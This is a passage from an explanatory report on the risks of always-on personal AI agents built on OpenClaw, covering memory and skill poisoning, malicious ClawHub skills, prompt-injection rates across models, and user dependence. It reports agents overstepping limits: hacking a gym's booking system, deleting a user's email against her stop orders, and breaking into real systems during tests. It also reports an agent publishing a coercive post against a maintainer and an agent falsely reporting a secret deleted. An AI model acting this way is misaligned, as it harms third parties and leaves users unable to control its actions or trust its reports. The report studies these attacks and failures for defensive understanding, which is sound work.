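The study gives less evidence on how easily a stranger could plant the false content. The researchers planted false memories and identities by messaging the agent directly, as its owner would, and an agent has good reason to accept what its owner tells it. A stranger would have to plant them through an email or a web page, which is probably much harder. But once the false content was in place, the harmful action followed in 55% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and the type of file. If an email has a 1% chance of getting a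 note into memory, and the note leads to the harmful action three times in four, the attack succeeds 0.75% of the time. Waiting therefore lowers the attacker's chance of success only slightly, and it makes the theft much harder to trace.

Wang, Tu and colleagues tested defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest attack success rates. The best defence, a security skill that made the agent go through a checklist before acting, cut those rates to 17.5% for poisoned knowledge and 9.2% for poisoned identity, but only to 63.8% for poisoned skills. In a separate test on all four models, they told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory and identity files. The share of malicious changes it accepted fell from 87% to 5%, but it also rejected most legitimate ones, so it could hardly learn anything new about its owner.

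### Malicious skills on ClawHub

An attacker can also avoid the need for prompt injection by getting users to install a malicious skill themselves. OpenClaw users find skills on the ClawHub marketplace. In early 2026, publishing there required only a description file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). An installed skill can act through the accounts the agent is logged in to. Security researchers at Unit 42 write that a malicious skill, once installed, has "complete control over the agent's identity".

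On February 1, 2026, the security company Koi (2026) reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills on ClawHub were malicious, about 12%. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of these included instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords from Macs. Two weeks after its first report, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Another security company, Antiy, had already attributed 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. Antiy's count was earlier but higher, so the two companies presumably counted in different ways.

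The share of malicious skills was much lower by spring. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined 66,157 ClawHub skills collected on April 20 and confirmed 627 as malicious, or about 0.9%. Part of the drop may reflect a stricter definition of "confirmed". Two publishers accounted for 88% of the malicious skills. One, which published 354 of them, also appears in *ASTELD* (2026) as a major source of the February wave, so ClawHub seems to have left many of these skills up for more than two months. All of both publishers' skills were gone by July 15.

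Scanning catches some malicious skills, but different scanners often flag different skills. ClawHub's operators have three scanners check each skill, and *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) published the results for 67,453 skills. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) notes that, of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, more than 80% were flagged by one scanner alone and only 0.69% by all three. Ordinary scanners look for harmful code, but a skill can also do damage through plain English instructions to the model. Attackers can also publish a harmless skill and change it after people have installed it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied popular skills and later added code that steals credentials. One family of copies had 1.7 million downloads, although attackers on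 ClawHub have inflated download counts before.

The risk from fake skills depends little on whether a model's weights are open. In November, Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* described a campaign against users of Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on a closed model. One of the fake skills had passed three security scans and was still available. People who run their own agent software are more exposed mainly because they choose their own skills, while a company that hosts an agent can decide which add-ons to allow.

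### Exposed agents and the Moltbook leak

Some attackers can take control through an agent's gateway, the part that receives messages, without sending anything for the model to read. OpenClaw's gateway normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but someone who wants to reach their agent from work may open the gateway to the internet and forget to set a strong password. Wang, Tu and colleagues cite the outlet HackMag's count of more than 220,000 OpenClaw installations, which its headline described as exposed to the internet. In such counts, "exposed" usually means that a scan got a reply, so many of these agents may still have required a password. But if someone finds a flaw in the gateway's login, every exposed agent becomes a target, even those with passwords.

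The Moltbook leak shows how a service that many agents use can put all of them at risk. Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a social network where AI agents post and their owners mostly watch. Within days, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its main database. The database held private messages between agents, roughly 35,000 email addresses, and access tokens for about 1.5 million agent accounts, which belonged to only about 17,000 people. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz.

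The tokens gave access to Moltbook accounts, not to the owners' email or banks, although some private messages contained keys to other services. The ability to edit posts was arguably more dangerous than the leak because agents read Moltbook regularly. An attacker could have delivered a prompt injection to thousands of them by editing one popular post.

### How small rates add up

A success rate of 1% per attack sounds low, but an always-on agent reads a great deal. Suppose it reads 100 messages from outsiders a day and that one in 1,000 is hostile. Both numbers are invented for illustration. The agent then meets about 36 attacks a year. If each succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in a year is:

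1 − (1 − *p*)^36.5

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is about 31%. At 10% per attack, it is about 98%. To keep the yearly chance below 4%, the model would have to fail only about once in 1,000 attacks. Keeping hostile messages away from the agent works just as well. If one message in 10,000 were hostile and each attack had a 1% chance of success, the yearly chance would also be about 4%.

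In the competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average.

Attacks on an agent aren't fully independent, because a model that resists a message once will probably resist an identical one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimated the size of this effect for a very small open-weight model, which followed the most effective planted instructions about 45% of the time. Ten independent attempts would succeed at least once in 99.5% of cases, compared with 93.6% for ten copies of the same message. The effect could be larger for a model that resists most attacks, because if it reliably ignores a trick, it will ignore every copy.

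An attack doesn't have to work on any particular person's agent. If someone sent one message to a million agents and it worked on 0.5% of them, they would control 5,000. If one company hosted all the agents, it might notice the same strange request reaching thousands of accounts and block it for everyone. If the agents ran in a million separate homes, each household would see at most one odd message.

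### What open weights change for attackers and defenders

An attacker with a copy of the woman's model can practise on it, and practice makes attacks much more effective. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which assesses AI models for the government, showed this in an early test on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time, while the best attack that testers developed specifically for that model worked 81% of the time. Claude's weights are closed, so attackers can evidently practise on closed models too, but only through the company's service, where the company can spot them and close their accounts.

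Attackers can practice on an open-weight model privately and without limit. This can also be more efficient, because they can use the weights to calculate how each change to a message affects the probability that the model produces the harmful request, and have a program improve the message automatically. The finished attack then threatens every copy of that model until its users switch to another version.

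The attacker still doesn't have a copy of the whole agent. The model reads the woman's instructions, notes and tools, and she may run a compressed version of it that behaves a little differently. Even with the same model and the same surrounding text, many of the competition's successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues ran them again.

Attacks developed on a weak open model also transfer poorly to a strong closed one. None of the attacks that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. But the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. People who run weaker models at home therefore have to worry about attacks developed on closed models as well.

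Local users may also lack the protection of a hosting company, which can add filters around the model and replace a vulnerable version overnight. A newer version can be much harder to attack. In tests reported in the AI company Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a standard attack succeeded 17.9% of the time on the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash and never on its successor, V4.1 Flash. People still running the older version at home may never hear that the new one is safer. Users also have to check that they have the developer's version, because anyone can publish an altered copy with hidden behaviour.

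Defenders gain from open weights too. Researchers can look inside the model for signs that it is following planted text, or train it to resist such text, as Meta did with SecAlign. Users of a closed model have to wait for the company to do either. A local user can also test one version thoroughly, knowing it won't change. These advantages depend on someone doing the work and on users installing the result. Attackers need only download the weights, so for most households they probably gain more than defenders at present.

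### Are open-weight models easier to hijack?

Open-weight models vary widely in how often they follow planted instructions. Reflection AI tested its own model, Beam, and ten other open-weight models on two sets of tasks, using one planted message that posed as the user. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max followed the message less than 1% of the time. Beam followed it 3.1% of the time on one set and 3.6% on the other, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 32.5% and 38.6%. Inkling 1T had the highest rates, 43.4% and 45.4%. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which is small enough for a laptop, followed it 3.0% of the time on one set and 17.0% on the other. Reflection AI was testing competitors' models as well as its own, but it reported that several of them did better than Beam.

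Model size doesn't seem to explain the differences in resistance to prompt injection. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested seven open-weight models with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters against the same attacks, and all of them failed 53% to 64% of the time. Inkling 1T, whose name suggests a trillion parameters, did worst in Reflection AI's tests. Training against injection probably matters more than size, which would help people who can only run small models.

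Four studies from 2026 tested open and closed models side by side.

| Study | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues (March) | Kimi K2: 4.8% | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8.5% |
| *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) (June) | DeepSeek-R1: 31%; Llama 4 Maverick: 35% | GPT-5.2: 37% |
| *AutoPI* (2026) (November) | Qwen3.6-35B: 10.4% | Claude Haiku 5.5: 4.1% |
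| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) (November) | Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: 84% to 90% | Claude Sonnet 5: 10.7%; GPT-4o: 55.8% |

The percentages are comparable only within a row, because each study used different attacks. The most resistant model in three of the four rows is a closed one from Anthropic, but closed models also have the highest rate in two rows. The gap in the last row is large mostly because that row compares small models from 2024 and earlier with a recent flagship. *AutoPI* comes closest to the choice a home user faces, because it tested a current mid-sized open model on the researchers' own hardware. Standard attacks succeeded against that model about two and a half times as often as against a small hosted one.

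CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is the most careful government comparison of how easily models can be hijacked. In September 2025, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models easier to trick than leading American ones into sending phishing emails and giving up login details. GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese open-weight model, did much better. CAISI planted attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, choosing the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI then used a program that kept inventing new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

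CAISI tested the closed models with their companies' filters switched on and the open ones without any, as someone would run them at home. This fairly compares what people actually use, but the filters may account for some of the closed models' lead. Testers also disagree about GLM-5.2. The security company F5 gave it 46.58 in July on an index where higher scores are better, far below Claude Sonnet 5 at 93.08 and the open-weight Qwen3.5 at 81.13. F5's index also counts users' attempts to get forbidden answers, so a model could score badly and still be hard to hijack.

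A model that resists every public attack in a test may still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Reflection AI had the security company Gray Swan test Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Some of these tests ran inside OpenClaw. Few attempts worked, but the attacker eventually succeeded in most scenarios. A home user can't count on noticing the failed attempts, because each one may look like ordinary unwanted email.

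## Mistakes and unrequested actions without an attacker

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it, because users leave most of the limits on their requests unstated. Someone who asks an agent for a place in a full gym class assumes it won't take another person's. In August 2026, an OpenClaw agent asked to book a class reportedly hacked the gym's booking system and removed someone from the waiting list (Bonk, 2026, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*). Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* adds that the agent said "sorry about that" and that it was trying to move its user up the list.

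A human assistant would know not to do this without being told. A model has to infer such limits from its training, and it may get them wrong when the permitted methods fail and a forbidden one is available. Users can't list every forbidden method in advance, and an agent may break even a limit they have stated.

### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to act as people intend. On February 23, 2026, she connected OpenClaw to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but this time the agent began deleting mail. It kept going when she told it from her phone to stop, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it (SmarterArticles, *AI Agents Overstep One in Five*, 2026).

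TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only an attempt to delete them. Yue had given the agent its access and its instruction, but nobody had told it to delete anything. She later called the episode a "rookie mistake".

Yue attributed the failure to context compaction, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches that limit, the agent software replaces older text with a shorter summary. Yue's rule was one short sentence among many emails. If the summary left it out, the model still had her request to clean up the inbox but no longer had the rule against deleting. The test inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of good results there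 would not have exposed this problem.

Yue's explanation fits the facts, but it is her inference. She had also removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and she said she might have missed something. When she asked whether the agent remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This is consistent with her explanation, because her question had just put the rule back in the model's context. The agent also promised that it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Unless that promise was saved to persistent memory, it could not affect later sessions.

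Where the user writes a rule therefore matters. OpenClaw adds a set of instruction files to the model's input on every turn (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026, *Agents of Chaos*). A rule in one of those files survives compaction, while a rule typed into the chat may not. The rule is still only text, though, and the agent can edit the files.

Compaction happens in the agent software, so it can affect both open-weight and closed models. It may happen sooner on a home computer, where the working text shares limited memory with the model's weights.

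### The attack on a software maintainer

Twelve days before Yue lost control of her agent, another OpenClaw agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code. Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts in Python. The agent's account, crabby-rathbun, had proposed a minor speed improvement in response to a task labelled as good for beginners. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the account replied with a link to the post (Willison, 2026).

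In the post, the agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping". It wrote that he had rejected the code because he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", not because anything was wrong with the code. Anthropic (2026) interprets the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

At first it was unclear how much of this the agent had done itself. 404 Media called it an "alleged AI agent" and noted that people had been posing as agents on Moltbook. The operator later came forward anonymously and, according to an account preserved on Longterm Wiki, described a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The operator had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing, and left it running for six days after the post without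 explaining why.

A human operator therefore chose the agent's purpose and let it continue for six days after the attack, so it is hard to say that the agent went further than the operator would accept. The operator is also anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check whether anyone prompted or edited the post.

The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine and gave it its own accounts. This kept the operator's personal data out of the agent's reach but did not protect Shambaugh. Each of the companies behind the models could have noticed part of what was happening, whereas no AI company would have seen any of it if the agent had been fully local.

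### Six agents and twenty testers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues gave each of six OpenClaw agents a virtual machine, email, persistent memory, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The paper describes eleven cases where something went wrong and five where the agents resisted.

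Some failures began with a routine request that didn't say when to stop. A tester asked one of the Kimi agents, Ash, to write the time of its last check into a file and then monitor that file. Ash started two background programs that would run forever and announced "Setup Complete!" When the tester asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left both programs running and offered to build a bigger version.

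The agents also did much of what people other than their owners asked. The testers were looking for such failures, but many of their requests used no hidden text or technical trick. Ash gave one tester a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a tester the social security number in an email, but sent the whole email when asked for it, including the number, bank account and medical details. A curious colleague could make the same request without thinking of it as an attack.

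Part of the problem is that the agent has to work out who is in charge from the text it receives. One tester changed his Discord display name to match Ash's owner's. Ash noticed in the original channel that the account's permanent ID didn't match, but in a new private channel it accepted the name and deleted its own memory and instruction files when he asked.

The clearest false report came after Natalie Shapira, who didn't own Ash, told it a made-up password in confidence and then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email setup, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. Ash then reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message on the mail provider's website. The reset had deleted only the agent's own connection to the mailbox, which the owner had to reinstall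 by hand. An agent can make this kind of mistake without intending to deceive anyone, because a command can finish without an error and the model can then report the intended result without checking it.

Another agent, Quinn, failed because of the company serving its model. When a researcher asked about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, Moonshot AI's service cut off the answer with "An unknown error occurred". Running the same weights at home would avoid such interruptions, but not refusals trained into the model.

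People initiated most of the agents' actions. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to work independently. Two agents once seemed to be stuck answering each other, and an owner shut one down in alarm, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. When the researchers set up a loop between agents on purpose, it lasted at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly 45,000 words.

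The study therefore gives better evidence about how agents respond to people than about what they do overnight. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that these failures can happen, and did not try to estimate how often. The study also doesn't support a ranking of the two models, because the agents didn't all face the same tests. Both Claude agents followed strangers' requests too, so this weakness isn't limited to open-weight models.

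### When tested models attacked real systems

More capable models can do more damage when they pursue a task too far. In September 2026, Anthropic analysed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find hidden data on a simulated network. They were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Nobody had asked the models to attack outsiders. Anthropic found that they had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and were willing to cause harm to finish the task. In a later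 simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July, after deliberately giving models internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 runs out of 122 in which an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code.

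The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. A model may therefore take a harmful action even when it can recognise the harm.

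A personal agent's tasks are much milder than these tests, which asked for a break-in and ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Some of UK AISI's runs also wrongly led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and UK AISI saw no clear sign of it outside testing. The gym booking, which became public six days after UK AISI's report, would be a small counterexample if the accounts are accurate.

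Other conditions of the tests are also normal for personal agents. They have internet access, work for hours without supervision and, if fully local, often have no outside filters. Most households don't monitor their agents. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in the year's test incidents.

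### Seven harmful errors a year

Continuous running turns a low error rate into a regular event. By default, OpenClaw wakes the model every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, which is 48 times a day. At about four actions each time, that makes roughly 200 actions a day. If one action in 10,000 does harm, the user should expect:

200 × 365 ÷ 10,000 = 7.3 harmful errors a year

Someone who used the same model for five actions a day would experience a harmful error about once every five and a half years, and would probably be looking at the screen when it happened. If a smaller model running at home made harmful errors ten times as often and took 200 actions a day, its user would face 73 a year.

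The rate of one harmful error in 10,000 actions is an assumption. The nearest measurement comes from researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, who found in October 2026 that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of several thousand test runs, according to SmarterArticles. If a typical run had 50 actions, that would be about one overstep in every 235 actions. The assumed rate would then mean that roughly one overstep in 43 did harm, which doesn't seem far-fetched. But an overstep in a test may be harmless, and the tests may have been harder than ordinary errands. The 19.2% figure doesn't show how often agents would err over weeks of personal tasks, or how open-weight models in particular would do.

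Users can't easily measure the rate of harmful errors themselves. By a common statistical rule of thumb, after a number of actions without a harmful error, the true rate could plausibly still be as high as three divided by that number. An agent that completes 6,000 actions in a month without a harmful error could therefore still have an error rate of one in 2,000, or about 36 harmful errors a year. This estimate also assumes that next month's work will resemble last month's, but Yue's main inbox differed from her test inbox.

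Errors also tend to come in clusters, so an average of seven a year could mean several months with none and then many in one morning. Yue's agent seems to have made one mistake and repeated it on message after message. A cluster can be over before anyone reacts. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, a developer's coding agent allegedly deleted more than 460 files a second.

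### Errors that can't be undone

Most of the seven might be trivial. If an agent puts a message in the wrong folder, the user can move it back. Deleted mail usually stays in a trash folder for a while, and the user can restore lost files from a backup, provided the agent couldn't reach the backup too. But the user has to notice the mistake in time, and an agent that wrongly reports success makes this less likely.

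Suppose that 20 of the 200 daily actions are hard to reverse and that the agent gets them wrong at the same rate as the others. The user would then face a lasting error about once every 16 months, which is rare enough that she could have stopped checking by the time it happens.

A user can apologize for a message their agent sent, but the recipient has already read it. Matt Robb could disconnect Muse after the Marketplace sale, but the buyer still had his address. Publication is even harder to reverse because other people repeat and add to what they read. Ars Technica's article about the attack on Shambaugh included quotes he had never said. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh suspects that a chatbot made them up because it could not read his site, which blocks AI agents. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes.

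Some mistaken payments are harder to recover than others. A card company may reverse a mistaken purchase, but recovering a bank transfer sent to the wrong person can depend on that person's cooperation. Even if the user gets the money back, they may have missed a rent payment in the meantime.

Medical errors can look harmless in the software. Suppose the pregnant woman's agent moves her scan to make room for a meeting. It asks the clinic for a new time and tells her the scan is rebooked, but the clinic never confirms. She could restore the old calendar entry in a second, but some prenatal screening is possible only during a window of about three weeks in pregnancy, which may have passed by the time she finds out. A rule requiring her approval before payments and outgoing messages might have caught the request to the clinic, but not the false report that the scan was booked.

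## Dependence on an agent and its influence over its user

The moved scan does the most harm if the woman has stopped checking. A year earlier she would have phoned the clinic herself and noticed that nobody had given her a new time. Now she reads the agent's summary and trusts it, with good reason, because it is nearly always right. Such dependence can grow without any attack or serious error, and it makes the eventual error more harmful.

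People use the word "dependence" for at least four things. Emotional reliance means turning to the agent for comfort or company and missing it when it is gone. Loss of skill means getting worse at something, such as disputing a bill, because the agent always does it. Handing over judgement means letting the agent settle what you think of someone or what you ought to do. Practical lock-in means that leaving is too much trouble, because one agent holds years of notes and the links to every account. Each can occur without the others, so someone who finds their agent irritating may still be unable to leave it.

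Most of the research is on chatbots. An agent's constant presence, its initiative and its intimate knowledge of its user could each plausibly deepen dependence. Researchers have tested only some of these features, and the results for intimate knowledge are weaker than one might expect.

### Loneliness and attachment

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an early trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but so did time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have had another cause, such as the season.

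People who chatted longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so growing loneliness may have led them to chat more. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers warned that they couldn't tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

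Later trials test cause and effect more directly by controlling how the chatbot behaves. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some got a version designed to build a relationship with them through jokes, simulated feelings and signs of interest, and others got a cooler one. The warmer versions raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Over the four weeks, people found these versions less engaging but grew more attached to them. A month of use brought no measurable benefit to mental or social health.

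A personal agent mostly runs errands, so a trial of practical use may be more relevant. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users, 84.4% of whom used it mainly for productivity. They randomly assigned half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and half for one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce this. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by about 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The two-week group also saw more people face to face, and didn't spend measurably more or less time working.

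Some participants explained why in written answers, 7.7% of which mentioned turning to friends, family or colleagues with questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own feelings, which could have inflated the result. In addition, 42.3% of the answers described little or no change. Still, the study suggests that an assistant can reduce human contact even if it doesn't act like a friend.

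If that is right, agents could have a larger effect than chatbots, because they take over entire interactions with other people. The woman's agent phones the clinic and haggles with the man buying her old desk, so she speaks to neither. An agent could also help by acting on its own initiative, as when Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister. No trial has yet compared the two effects.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, directly tested the effect of giving a model intimate information about its user. For five days, 992 people talked to a model about their relationships. The model either had memory of earlier sessions, had a profile of the person from a survey, or had no information about them. People grew closer to the model at about the same rate in all three groups. Memory seemed to make them disclose slightly more and accept a few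 more of the model's plausible suggestions, though not its impossible ones. Repeated contact mattered more than how much information the model had about them. But an agent with access to five years of email has far more information about its user than these models had after five days, and the agent's user can't easily avoid repeated contact.

### Skills that fade when the agent does the work

Short experiments have shown fairly clearly that people learn less when an AI gives them the answers. In the second experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 people worked through fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. People who had been given access to GPT-5 solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the others.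 The first experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its rules for excluding people probably removed more weak performers from the group without AI.

How people used the help seems to matter. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. The researchers didn't assign these habits, so part of the difference may come from the kind of people who chose each one. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a similar result from a randomised school trial. Unrestricted AI help with mathematics lowered students' later unaided scores, but a version built as a tutor largely avoided this.

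An agent that disputes a bill doesn't give its user hints. She sees at most the outcome, and she doesn't even have to ask for help, which may also matter. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people asked for help more often when asking had less of a downside, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone. The second finding is only a correlation, since weaker players may have asked more. An agent that acts on its own initiative removes the downside of asking entirely.

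These experiments mostly measured practice that people missed during a quarter of an hour, whereas the fear about agents is that adults will lose abilities they have had for years. The best-known evidence comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that they found growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of unaided examinations afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not randomise anyone, so other changes at the clinics could explain some or all of the drop.

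Some skills are not worth preserving, such as navigating by the stars, which hardly anyone needs to do now. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which is whether people who delegate more retain less skill, in several settings and after ruling out that less skilled people delegate more. The skills most worth keeping are probably those a user needs to supervise a personal agent. For example, someone who no longer knows what her electricity usually costs won't notice when the agent pays a bill twice.

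### Handing over judgement

The largest study of how people defer to AI in real life is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used AI models to sort 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't their own, or take actions they would later disown. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

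The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried some moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software. Many users asked the model to write complete messages to partners and relatives and to say when to send them. Some came back upset after sending one, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". About one conversation in 5,600 showed signs that the user had acted out of line with their values. That is probably an undercount, because most people who regret a message don't go back to tell the chatbot.

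The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that these people would have written better messages alone. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than to conversations in general, so the problem may persist if companies train models on such ratings. That training may teach a model to take over users' decisions, because users like it at the time.

When a chatbot drafts a message, the user has to copy it and press send, which gives her a moment to reconsider. An agent with standing permission to answer her mail removes that moment. Even when it asks first, it frames the choice. For example, it might ask "Shall I tell your brother you can't come?" instead of "Do you want to go?", and she may answer while distracted. Since the agent has read years of her messages, the draft may sound so much like her that she doesn't check whether it says what she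 thinks.

Deferring to an agent can be sensible, just as it is sensible to let an accountant decide how to fill in a form. It becomes a problem when the decision depends on what the user cares about and she has stopped asking herself what that is.

### Years of memory and every account

Users can be locked in to an agent even if they feel no affection for it and have lost none of their own abilities. After three years, the woman's agent has records of which relatives don't speak to each other and which pharmacy stocks her medicine. It has permissions for perhaps thirty accounts and runs scheduled jobs she has forgotten setting up. If she stops using it, she may discover one of these jobs only when a prescription doesn't arrive.

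A company can charge more when switching to another agent is hard. Suppose the switch would take a user a weekend, which she values at $300. If the company raised its price by $12 a month, she would pay $288 more over two years, so staying would still cost her less than switching. The more the agent does for her, the longer the switch takes and the more the company can charge.

Some of what an agent knows is easy to move to another agent. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited people to use a new chatbot and asked those who already used AI to bring a handoff document in which their old assistant described their preferences. A user switching agents could do the same. But the old agent writes the document, and the user can't easily tell what it left out. The document also doesn't carry over logins, approval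 rules or half-finished negotiations.

Someone who runs OpenClaw keeps the agent's memory when they change models, and open weights also help protect them from losing the model. Neither helps much with the thirty accounts, and a user whose household depends on homemade scripts may be locked in to their own computer.

### When an agent makes someone more independent

Some people are far better off depending on an agent than on what they depended on before. A man whose hands are too impaired to type may rely on his daughter to open his bank letters. An agent that reads them aloud and fills in forms at his spoken request gives him back some privacy, and lets his daughter visit without having to do his paperwork. Someone with a chronic illness may have two good hours a day and spend one of them on hold with an insurer. An agent can wait on hold instead, and keep track of appointments on days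 when the person can't.

Losing skills is less of a concern here, because the agent often does things the person couldn't do anyway. The agent's company may also be worth more, since someone housebound may have nobody else to talk to on a given evening. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness.

The trials probably miss such people. To join the study by Zhao and colleagues, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and anyone who needs an assistant to read their post would probably have refused. The study's finding that people saw more of others without AI may not hold for someone who can't easily leave the house. Practical lock-in, however, is more dangerous for them than for anyone else. If the company ends the service, most users lose a convenience, but the man loses access to his own bank account until someone finds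 a replacement.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

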